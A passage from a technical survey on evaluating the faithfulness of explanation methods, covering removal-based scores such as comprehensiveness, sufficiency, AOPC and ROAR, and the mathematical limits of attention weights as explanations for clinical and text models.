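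By 2025 Brinner and Zarrieß had built a model that explains its predictions without losing accuracy. On film reviews it reached an F1 of 0.975, against 0.965 for a standard classifier and 0.930 to 0.955 for the selector-based models they compared. They attribute its small lead over the standard classifier to chance variation between training runs. The model classifies the full text and outputs a mask in the same pass. During training it also runs on the masked text and on the remainder, and the loss rewards masks that let the model predict the correct label from the masked text but not from the remainder. These extra runs update only the mask, so the classifier never has to learn to classify fragments. This design avoids the loss of accuracy but removes the bottleneck, so words outside the mask can still influence the prediction.

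## How explanations are scored and where the scores mislead

Researchers usually test a map by altering the record and running the model again, whether the map comes from attention, a selector or a mask fitted to one patient. If hours 17 and 18 produced the prediction, removing them should change it, and keeping only those two hours should roughly preserve it. Most published scores are versions of these two experiments. They don't require human labels, but they have other problems.

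### Removing the evidence, or keeping nothing else

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full record $x$. Write $S$ for the hours the explanation names, $x_{-S}$ for the record without them, and $x_S$ for the record with only them. The standard definitions come from ERASER, a benchmark for text classifiers that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020:

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{-S}), \qquad \mathrm{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_S)$$

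Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of dying. The probability falls to 0.35 without hours 17 and 18 of the input, and to 0.74 with only those hours. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06, and lower is better.

The two scores can disagree when the input repeats the same evidence. If the patient had the same crisis again at hours 20 and 21, removing either pair of hours might barely change the prediction, because the other pair remains. Each pair would then score poorly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency, even though the model used all four hours.

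The score also depends on the choice of class. Nnamdi and colleagues measure comprehensiveness as the fall in confidence in the class the model originally predicted. For a patient with a 31% risk of death, that class is survival, at 0.69. If hours 17 and 18 had raised the risk from 10% to 31%, removing them would raise confidence in survival to 0.90, and comprehensiveness would be −0.21. The explanation would receive a negative score even though it correctly identified the hours that raised the risk.

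Both scores depend on how many hours the explanation may name, so researchers often average over several budgets. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average comprehensiveness when the top share $f$ of the inputs disappears, for each $f$ in a set $F$:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \big[ p(x) - p(x_{-S_f}) \big]$$

If removing one, two and four hours lowers our patient's probability by 0.20, 0.45 and 0.52, the AOPC is their average, 0.39. The drop can also shrink as more input is removed. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains hospital predictions with TI-SAE, which breaks a model's hidden states into recurring patterns and selects the patterns behind each prediction. In one of the paper's tests on deaths in MIMIC-III, replacing the top 30% of measurements lowered the probability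 by 0.200 on average, but replacing the top 50% lowered it by only 0.146. Presumably the extra replacements removed evidence that had been lowering the probability.

Deletion and insertion curves carry the same idea through the whole input. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applies them to a network that predicts grocery sales from the previous 90 days. The deletion test blanks the days from most to least important and records how far the forecast has moved after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank input, restores the days in the same order, and records how far the forecast still is from the original. Both tests then repeat the procedure in random order. With $D(k)$ the distance from the original forecast after $k$ steps, the scores are the average gaps between the two orders:

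$$G_{\mathrm{del}} = \overline{D_{\mathrm{ranked}}(k) - D_{\mathrm{random}}(k)}, \qquad G_{\mathrm{ins}} = \overline{D_{\mathrm{random}}(k) - D_{\mathrm{ranked}}(k)}$$

Over 30 series, the gaps averaged 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, both statistically significant, but their standard deviations across series were 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps were normally distributed, the importance ranking would do worse than a random order for nearly one series in five on deletion and more than one in four on insertion. A good average is therefore weak evidence about the explanation of any particular forecast, and beating a random order is an easy test anyway.

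Fidelity error, the simplest of the scores, is $|p(x) - p(x_S)|$ averaged over patients. For our patient it is 0.06, the same as sufficiency. The two scores differ when the selected hours alone give a higher prediction than the full input. If hours 17 and 18 alone gave 0.95, sufficiency would be −0.15, which looks better than 0.06, while fidelity error would rise to 0.15.

### Several quantities called sufficiency

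Papers use the word "sufficiency" for quantities with different scales and even opposite directions. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses ERASER's definition. Nnamdi and colleagues use the word for the AUROC the model reaches on the selected hours, and elsewhere for the probability it gives one patient's predicted class on those hours. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses a version that compares the selected input with a completely blank one. The table applies each definition to our patient, assuming that a blank record gives a probability of 0.10.

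| Source | Quantity | Our patient | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamp and colleagues | Fall in probability | 0.06 | Low |
| Nnamdi and colleagues, single patients | Probability on the selected hours | 0.74 | High |
| Nnamdi and colleagues, whole test set | AUROC on the selected hours | No value for one patient | High |
| Huang and Chan | Share of the blank input's effect that the selected hours undo | 0.91 | High |

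The AUROC version is the furthest from measuring faithfulness. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it would not change if masking halved every patient's predicted risk. It also compares predictions with patients' actual outcomes rather than with the model's predictions on the full record.

### Lost evidence or a strange record?

The 0.74 comes from running the model on a record with 22 of its 24 hours blank. Hardly any real record looks like that, so the input is out-of-distribution and the model's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. The 0.35 has the same problem to a lesser degree. The fall of 0.45 may reflect the lost evidence, the unfamiliarity of a record with missing hours, or both. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the usual replacements for words, such as zero vectors and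 random tokens.

One control is to remove the same number of inputs at random. When Yeo and colleagues deleted random measurements from ICU records, the average AOPC was between 0.004 and 0.012, depending on the model, while the best explanation for each model scored between 0.071 and 0.252. Missing measurements in general therefore do not account for the large scores. But these are averages of signed changes, so rises and falls can cancel out. The control also accounts only for how unusual a record typically looks after random deletions, which leave a different kind of gap from deleting every reading from a single crisis.

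Hooker and colleagues introduced a more thorough fix in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on examples with blanks, test examples with blanks are no longer unlike its training data.

ROAR removes the features an explanation ranks highest and retrains, so it tests a different model from the one the explanation described. If ROAR removes systolic blood pressure, the new model can use mean blood pressure instead and lose almost no accuracy, so an explanation that correctly identified systolic pressure would look worthless. ROAR therefore tests whether other features in the data can replace the removed information, which is closer to testing what any good model would use. It also takes a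 lot of computation, since testing ten explanation methods at five removal levels, with three training runs each, would require 150 new models.

Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, get by with one extra model. They study networks that predict what a person will watch from the person's viewing history. Model A trains on complete histories and supplies the importance scores. Model B has the same architecture but trains on histories in which each step has a 5% chance of being blank. To score an explanation, they sort the steps by importance, divide them into about 20 groups of 5%, blank one group at a time, and record model B's average probability $y_g$. If $\bar\phi_g$ is the average importance in group $g$, the score is the correlation

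$$c_f = \frac{\sum_g (\bar\phi_g - \bar\phi)(y_g - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_g (\bar\phi_g - \bar\phi)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g (y_g - \bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar\phi$ and $\bar y$ are averages over groups. A value near −1 means that blanking the more important steps lowers the probability more. (EVAL-X, a related check on learned selectors, trains its second model on random subsets of the input.)

On histories of 100 short videos, Integrated Gradients scored −0.97 for a convolutional network. Attention weights traced through the layers of a plain transformer scored +0.93, so blanking the steps with the most attention lowered the probability least. Random scores averaged −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the +0.93 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same method scored −0.95 for the same architecture on film ratings. Gradient-weighted attention for the plain transformer scored −0.83 on the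 videos and −0.99 on the films, but only −0.31 on video histories of 1,000 steps. For two other transformers, it stayed below −0.9 at that length.

These results are informative about attention, but the explanation describes model A while the test runs on model B, and two equally accurate models can rely on different steps. If A relied on a step that B did not, an explanation that correctly identified that step would lose points. B's training also blanked about five random steps in a hundred, which matches the test in number but would almost never include all five of the most important steps. Because B was trained only with light blanking, the method cannot test sufficiency, which requires blanking nearly everything.

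### Zero, average and missing

Removal scores, like post-hoc attributions, depend on what replaces the removed value. Suppose a doctor ordered a lactate test at hour 17 and the result was 6, which is dangerously high.

Setting the lactate value to zero describes a patient with no lactate at all, which is physically impossible and, if anything, looks healthier than normal. Many pipelines first rescale each variable so that its average is zero, and then setting the value to zero sets it to the average. An average value describes a patient who had the test and got an ordinary result, so the input still reflects that somebody was worried enough to order it. Marking the value as missing describes a patient who never had the test, which removes both the result and the fact that it was ordered. If predicted risk falls when the value is set to the average, the model used the value, but a fall when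 it is marked as missing could come from losing either the result or the order.

Nnamdi and colleagues' mask multiplies everything in an hourly window, including the markers for missing measurements. If a marker of 1 means "missing", zeroing an hour gives the model the same input as an hour in which staff measured everything and every result was zero.

Yeo and colleagues compare three ways to remove a measurement from 48-hour ICU records: deleting it, substituting that variable's median in the training data, and substituting the same patient's nearest observed value in time. They prefer the last because it keeps the record realistic. The table gives AOPC for four explanation methods on two of their five models, averaged over three prediction tasks in both MIMIC collections. Both models are transformers, but the first sorts values into bins and the second, STraTS, takes the raw values.

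| Method | Binned: deleted | Binned: median | Binned: nearest | STraTS: deleted | STraTS: median | STraTS: nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| Dynamask | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.034 |

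Which explanation method scores best can depend on how the test replaces measurements. On STraTS, Dynamask is far ahead when measurements are deleted but falls behind Integrated Gradients under both other replacements. On the binned model, attention easily beats Integrated Gradients under deletion but loses to it under the other two. Attention there may pick out measurements whose presence matters more than their values, though deletion also changes the record more than the other replacements do.

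Methods also tend to do well when the test removes information the same way they do. Yeo and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with each variable's median as the reference point. When the test replaced values with medians, Integrated Gradients came first on three of the five models and within 0.002 of first on the other two. They also fitted Dynamask's masks separately for each kind of replacement, so its 0.252 comes from masks fitted for deletion.

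Replacing a value with the nearest observed one also has a drawback. If the patient's lactate was 5.8 at hour 13, substituting that for the 6 at hour 17 will hardly change the prediction, however heavily the model relies on lactate. This method detects reliance on sudden changes well but tends to miss reliance on values that stay abnormal for hours. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret without checking how much the replacement changed the values.

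### Searching for a high score

If an explanation selects two of 24 hours, there are only 276 possible selections. A program can try them all and keep the pair whose removal lowers the probability most, and no other explainer can then score higher on comprehensiveness for that patient. There are 42,504 ways to select five hours, which is still few enough to try them all on a small network. Zhou and Shah showed in 2023 that explainers can optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency directly by search, and Nnamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of what a new method should offer beyond a better score.

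Searching for the selection with the highest comprehensiveness is sure to find the most faithful one only if comprehensiveness is exactly what we mean by faithfulness. But comprehensiveness also rises when removing the selected hours leaves a record that the network handles badly. The score doesn't separate this effect from the loss of hours the prediction relied on, so the search will also pick hours whose absence confuses the model.

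Nnamdi and colleagues' own method searches for the selection $m$ that maximises

$$p(x_m) + \lambda \big( 1 - |p(x) - p(x_m)| \big) - \mu K(m)$$

Here $K(m)$ is the number of hourly windows or radiology report passages selected as evidence. The middle term is one minus the fidelity error, so a low fidelity error shows that the search worked but is not independent evidence that the explanation is right. With five pieces of evidence, dropping this term raised the average error from 0.040 to 0.080 and comprehensiveness from 0.111 to 0.137. The difference in comprehensiveness is less than two standard deviations across training runs, so it may not be reliable, but it suggests that the term led the search to match the original probability more closely by selecting evidence the model depended on slightly less.

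TI-SAE has a milder version of the same advantage. Training penalizes its selector for failing to reproduce the original prediction from the selected patterns and for choosing patterns whose removal changes the prediction too little. These penalties closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so its top AOPC on four of the five models is less surprising. However, the test replaces measurements in the record, while training removes internal patterns.

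The natural remedy is to score an explainer on a test it was not optimised for. For example, a mask fitted by deleting values could be tested by replacing values with the nearest observed ones, or on a series with planted evidence, where the right answer is known.

### Unequal amounts of evidence

An explanation that names ten hours will usually have better sufficiency than one that names two, because it keeps more of the record. Kamp and colleagues, for example, compared explanations for four models using posts that several people had annotated for hate speech. Sufficiency was better for all four when the explanation included every word that any annotator had marked than when it included only the words all annotators agreed on.

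Fixing the number of inputs solves this for masks, but some scores use the importance values themselves, and there the imbalance is harder to see. Huang and Chan examine a "soft" test for language models, due to Zhao and Shan, that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The test was meant to be gentler than deleting a fixed set of words. It measures the change in the model's predicted distribution by the Hellinger distance, which for probabilities $p_j$ and $p'_j$ is

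$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \Big[ \sum_j \big( \sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{p'_j} \big)^2 \Big]^{1/2}$$

With $P$ the original prediction, $P_0$ the prediction on a blank input, $P_{\mathrm{keep}}$ the prediction when important words tend to stay and $P_{\mathrm{drop}}$ the prediction when they tend to go, the soft scores are

$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ H(P, P_0) - H(P, P_{\mathrm{keep}})\big)}{H(P, P_0)}, \qquad \mathrm{NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\mathrm{drop}})}{H(P, P_0)}$$

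Higher is better for both. NS is the soft version of sufficiency and NC of comprehensiveness.

A method with generally larger importance scores keeps more words. On film reviews, the gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words on average, attention kept 17, and random importance scores kept 80. Random scores therefore reached an NS of 0.132, higher than Integrated Gradients at 0.089 and attention at 0.052, which suggests that the test is not measuring faithfulness.

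Huang and Chan fix this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average of $s_i^\alpha$ equals a target $\pi$. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which cuts the expected share of words kept from 50% to 36% without changing how the words rank. They then compare methods at the same $\pi$, for values from 5% to 95%.

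After this correction, random scores came last on NS for both language models, averaged over five datasets. But on NC, random scores still beat raw attention on one of the two models, 0.779 to 0.768. In Huang and Chan's curves for short film-review sentences, methods beat random scores only once $\pi$ passed about 0.5. It is unclear whether the models needed that much context or the methods had ranked the top words badly.

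Even equal counts do not guarantee equal information, because one ICU hour may contain a full blood panel and the next a single heart rate. Some explainers also assign importance to cells with no measurement. Removing an empty cell has no effect, so these methods waste some of their allotted removals. Yeo and colleagues avoided this by restricting every method to cells with real measurements.

### What good sufficiency leaves open

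If a model gives our patient 0.80 for every input, even a blank record, then any two hours have a sufficiency of exactly 0, which is supposed to indicate an ideal explanation. Something similar could happen in practice, because most ICU patients survive and a model may predict survival from almost any fragment of a record. Comparison with a blank record, as in Huang and Chan's NS, detects this problem, and so does comprehensiveness.

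Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency tracks how informative a selection is, using words that people had marked as the reasons for a label, across six text datasets and four small language models. If good sufficiency meant informative words, a second classifier should identify those words more easily, and training a model to attend to them should improve its predictions. Sufficiency did not correlate with how easily a classifier identified the words, and there were only weak, statistically insignificant signs at the level of whole datasets that it predicted the benefit of attention training.

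For individual texts, the relationship was often reversed. On one dataset, BERT models trained to attend to the marked words were 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. The largest such gap for GPT-Neo was 75 points, while ModernBERT had almost none. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and rename it "contextual impact".

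Part of the reversal may be arithmetic. The score is illustrated with the probability of the correct label. If a model gives that label a probability of only 0.10 on the full text, sufficiency cannot exceed 0.10, however useless the marked words are. Texts that the model gets wrong will therefore tend to have low sufficiency scores, which look good. Computing the score for the label the model actually predicted would remove this effect, but the underlying problem would remain because sufficiency measures only the difference between two predictions, not the size of either.

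### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues turn these complaints into a definition. An explanation is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires its importance scores to predict what the interventions do:

$$| \Delta \ell - \hat\Delta \ell | \le \xi$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's logit (its output before conversion to a probability) and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the scores imply. Validity requires the interventions to be ones for which the model has trained.

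For our patient, going from 0.80 to 0.35 changes the logit by about −2.0. An explanation that gave hours 17 and 18 contributions of 1.2 and 0.6 would predict a change of −1.8, which is off by 0.2. Whether that counts as faithful depends on $\xi$, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Raw attention weights cannot be tested this way without a rule for converting them into predicted effects, because a weight of 0.67 on hour 17 does not imply any particular change in the logit.

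Validity is the harder condition to meet in practice. Madsen and colleagues meet it for missing words by training their language model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts with any share of the words masked, from none to all, so the definition suits the model they present with it. The same approach would work for hospital records, but the model being explained would then be one trained to cope with gaps, and it may spread its reliance over more hours than an ordinary model does.

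Most clinical models are trained on only some of the kinds of missing data that removal tests create. If a model's training records include missing laboratory results, marking one lactate value as missing is a fair test, but blanking 19 hours out of 24 usually isn't. Nnamdi and colleagues train their predictor with all the evidence present and freeze it before the selector learns to choose, so the predictor is never trained on the kind of sparse records they later use to score it. By this definition, their removal scores are not valid, no matter how closely the probabilities match.

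## Mathematical arguments about attention weights

Removing hours from a record can confuse a network that has never seen such gaps. The equations of attention allow another kind of test, because some limits on what a weight can reveal follow from them whatever the data. In the one-layer classifier that Jain and Wallace write out, the score before the final squeeze into a probability is a weighted sum:

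$$s = \theta \cdot c = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad v_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The value $v_t$ is the score the patient would get if hour $t$ had all the weight. A heat map plots $\alpha_t$ but not $v_t$, which can be zero or negative, as can the factors that multiply the weight in RETAIN.

### Hidden states mix positions

Suppose hour 5 has an attention weight of 0.9, but the encoder built that hour's hidden state 30% from hour 5's readings and 70% from hour 2's. Hour 2 then supplies 0.63 of the weighted average and hour 5 only 0.27, even though the attention map highlights hour 5.

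In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer language model. They computed how strongly each hidden vector responds to small changes in each input word, and expressed each response as a share of the total. The word at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

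That is still far more than an equal share, since the texts averaged 58 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even in the last two layers, a position's own word was the largest single contributor about 70% of the time, and a simple learned transformation could recover 93% of the words from the last layer's vectors. So the labels under a heat map aren't arbitrary, but attention to a vector is not the same as attention to a word when only a tenth of the vector's content comes from that word. A clinical model avoids this problem only if its encoder processes each hour separately.

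### A large weight on a small value

If two hours have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 3, they contribute 0.09 and 0.30 to the score. The second hour therefore supplies over three-quarters of the total, even though it looks almost blank on the attention map.

These products split the score exactly, but they don't predict what happens when an hour is missing, because softmax then shares out its weight among the others. Without the first hour, the score jumps from 0.39 to 3. Without the second, it falls to 0.10. If the other hidden states stay the same, deleting hour $t$ lowers the score by

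$$s - s_{-t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}\,(v_t - s)$$

which is negative for the first hour. That hour adds 0.09 to the sum, yet its presence holds the score down by taking weight from an hour with a much larger value. Its influence depends on what we mean by its absence, just as it did for the missing lactate test.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the exact gradient for a one-layer transformer classifier. With a single head, and in the notation used here, it is

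$$\nabla_{x_t} s = \alpha_t \big[\, \nabla_{x_t} v_t + (v_t - s)\, \nabla_{x_t} e_t \,\big]$$

An input can affect the score through its own value (the first term) or through its attention score $e_t$, which shifts weight between it and the other inputs (the second term). The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms. In this model, which has no mixing, an input with a weight near zero therefore has little local influence, although a larger change to it could raise its weight. A large weight guarantees neither the size nor the direction of an input's influence, because the bracket may be close to zero or point the other way. Pale cells in an attention heatmap are better evidence of low influence than dark cells are of high influence, at least in a one-layer model.

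Real networks do pair large weights with small values. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write the output of a transformer head as $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector it multiplies. In BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage gets very large weights, and earlier researchers had suspected that heads attend to it as a way of doing nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's transformed vectors are short, and tend to be shorter when its weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it adds very little to the head's output. A clinical network could likewise learn to put a large weight on an uneventful hour that contributes little to its prediction, and the attention map would show that hour in dark red.

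The problem is milder for ordinary words. Their weights and vector lengths were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and in an average head the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of the mean. So an ordinary word with three times the weight of another will usually also add a longer weighted vector to the output.

### Different weights, same output

If all the hidden states are equal, their weighted average is the same whatever the weights are, so the heat map could show anything. Different weights can also give the same result when the hidden states differ. For example, if three hours have values of 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 produce a score of 1, as do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first map highlights the middle hour, and the second highlights the other two.

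Brunner and colleagues prove a general version for transformers. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed vectors, one for each of $d_s$ positions, so that a row of weights $a$ gives the output $aT$. Any change $\tilde a$ that satisfies

$$\tilde a\, T = 0, \qquad \tilde a \cdot \mathbf{1} = 0$$

leaves the output unchanged and the weights summing to one. Softmax weights are all strictly positive, so a small enough multiple of $\tilde a$ also keeps them positive. The only question is whether such an $\tilde a$ exists. Each head works with vectors of limited length $d_v$, so $T$ has at most $d_v$ independent columns, and the changes that satisfy both conditions form a space of dimension at least $d_s - d_v - 1$. Whenever the sequence is longer than $d_v + 1$, there are infinitely many valid sets of weights with exactly the same output. BERT's heads have $d_v = 64$, so a text of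 512 tokens leaves at least 447 dimensions of freedom.

A record of 24 hourly windows is well below that limit for a head of the same size, so the weights are unique as long as the 24 vectors are linearly independent. During a stable night, however, the vectors would be nearly identical, and very different weights would give nearly the same output. The limit also assumes that the whole output vector has to match. In a one-layer classifier only the score has to match, so the 24 weights must satisfy two equations (they sum to one and give the same score), and three windows are enough for alternatives to exist.

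Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head can't produce every valid set of weights. It computes attention scores from query and key vectors of length $d_k$, so its matrix of scores has rank at most $d_k$. They constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each of a sample of film reviews, 66 to 128 tokens long, and every alternative needed a higher rank than the head's limit of 64. They drew the alternatives at random, so the head may be able to produce others, and they conclude that the weights can still be non-unique. Their objection matters when we ask which other weights this head could have computed, but not when we ask whether the output depends on these particular weights, because a researcher can overwrite them.

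Non-uniqueness does not by itself make the weights unfaithful. A faithful explanation describes the computation that took place, and the network did use 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, even though other weights would have produced the same output. However, we can't infer the size of a weight's effect from the size of the weight, because part of the attention pattern has no effect on the output.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing that part. Their "effective attention" subtracts from the weights their projection onto the space of changes that $T$ maps to zero:

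$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{Proj}_{\{\tilde a \,:\, \tilde a T = 0\}}(a)$$

In the example with three hours, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These no longer sum to one, and in other cases some of them are negative. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, adjust the projection so that the weights still sum to one. The adjusted weights can still be negative, so they are not always a probability distribution, contrary to what the paper claims. With the same three values and original weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the adjusted projection gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The adjusted weights are still unique for a given output, but because some can be negative, they can't be read as shares of attention.

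### A weight has no sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an input raised or lowered a prediction. A dark cell at hour 17 in an attention heatmap may mean that the readings from that hour raised the predicted risk of death or that they lowered it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell. If confidence rose, the input had worked against the prediction it supposedly explained, and they counted a violation. The table gives the share of violations when they ranked inputs by raw attention, by attention times its gradient, and by versions of that product that kept only the gradient's size or only its sign.

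| Importance score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The scores in the third row can't be negative either, yet they produce far fewer violations than raw attention. Raw attention therefore probably does worse partly because it selects inputs with hardly any effect, and removing them moves the confidence slightly up or down more or less at random. The test counts every rise as a violation, however small, so 31% overstates how often the top word was strong evidence against the prediction.

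### Rollout, value norms and gradients

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, tackles the mixing of positions. A transformer layer adds its attention output to its input, so each position keeps some of its old content. Rollout assumes that the split is half and half. It averages the attention matrices of a layer's heads into $A^{(\ell)}$, and multiplies the results across the $L$ layers:

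$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I$$

Suppose that in the first layer, hour 5 places 0.8 of its attention on hour 2 and the rest on itself, while the other positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the position that summarises the record places 0.9 of its attention on hour 5 and 0.1 on hour 2. Rollout then assigns 0.27 to hour 5, 0.23 to hour 2 and the remaining 0.5 to the summary position. The two hours receive similar scores, even though the second-layer weights favour hour 5 by nine to one.

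Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They blanked each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. The average rank correlation between this effect and the word's importance was 0.29 when importance came from the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 when it came from rollout. On a pretrained model for film-review sentiment, however, the correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13 for rollout. They also warn that rollout favours early positions in networks where each position can attend only to earlier ones, which would matter for a clinical model that reads the hours only forwards.

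Rollout ignores values and signs. It also produces the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so the maps for "death" and "survival" would be identical.

Depth causes another difficulty, because each factor in the product averages over positions, and repeated averaging tends to shrink differences. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables. They measured the largest difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix, averaged over the test set, on a scale where 0 means identical rows and 1 means no overlap. This difference fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while accuracy hardly changed. In the deeper models, every variable had nearly the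 same row of weights, and that row was fairly close to uniform. Biccari and colleagues therefore treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads rather than as a faithful attribution.

Kobayashi and colleagues address this by replacing each weight with the length of the vector it contributes, $\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$. These lengths show that separator tokens contribute little despite their large weights, but a long vector affects the prediction only if the later layers are sensitive to its direction. In the simple classifier, a hidden state at right angles to $\theta$ has no effect on the score, however long it is. Lengths are also never negative, so they still don't show whether a token raises or lowers the score, and Liu and colleagues found that value norms did about as badly as raw attention on their test.

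Gradient-weighted attention uses the output itself to decide which directions count. In the version of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, each layer of an ordinary transformer gets a matrix

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_{\text{heads}}\left[ \left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} \odot A \right)^{+} \right]$$

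where $y$ is the model's output for the class to be explained, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. A relevance matrix starts as $R = I$, and each layer in turn updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The row of $R$ for the summary position gives the heat map. In the one-layer classifier, the derivative of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $v_t$, so the product of the weight and its derivative is $\alpha_t v_t$ before the method removes negative entries. This recovers the contributions of 0.09 and 0.30. The updates across layers account for mixing much as rollout does.

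A map that omits negative scores only partly fixes the sign problem. Suppose a reassuring hour has a weight of 0.7 and a value of −2, and a worrying hour has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1. Their contributions are −1.4 and 0.3. In such a map for "death", the reassuring hour is blank, although it affected the prediction more. Liu and colleagues' low violation rates come from a version that keeps negative scores. Both versions also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they leave out the input's effect on those weights, which is the second term in Lopardo and colleagues' gradient.

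The table shows how far each repair deals with the four problems.

| Method | Mixing | Size of values | Sign | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Approximately | No | No | No |
| Value norms | No | Length only | No | No |
| Effective attention | No | Removes zero vectors only | No | Yes |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues) | Approximately | Yes, for small changes | Hides opposing inputs | No |

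### When weights are informative

These arguments show that attention weights need not be faithful, but not how often they mislead in trained networks. Under some conditions, weights rank the contributions perfectly, such as when the encoder doesn't mix hours and every hour has the same positive value. But in that case any other weights would give the same score, and deleting an hour wouldn't change it. Attention affects the score only if the values differ, and then the weights alone don't determine the contributions.

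Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, looked for model designs in which attention weights track how informative the hidden states are about the output. They trained text classifiers and question-answering models with several encoders and kinds of attention. In each text they ranked the hidden states by weight, then pooled the top-ranked states from all texts, the second-ranked states, and so on. For each pool they estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the model's output. If higher weights go to more informative states, the mutual information should fall from each rank to the next.

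The average correlation between the two orderings was 0.80 with additive attention but only 0.45 with scaled dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use. It was highest, at 0.92, for additive attention on a bidirectional recurrent encoder. When the weights were close together, their order did not match the order of the information, so small differences in shade on a heat map are not very reliable.

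The 0.92 figure concerns hidden states, which mix information from different inputs, so it doesn't show which input the information came from. It also describes averages over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show that one patient's map is reliable.

Some clinical evidence is more favourable. *CVTA* (2026) presents a model that attends to variables in irregularly timed patient data. Setting the weights of the three most-attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while doing the same to the least-attended variables had almost no effect. The weights evidently affect that model's predictions, but we should expect such a gap from the deletion formula, because the factor $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ is about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. Removing a heavily weighted variable will nearly always change the output more than removing one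 with very little weight, even if another ranking would have found variables that mattered more.

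## What a learned bottleneck guarantees and how it can leak the answer

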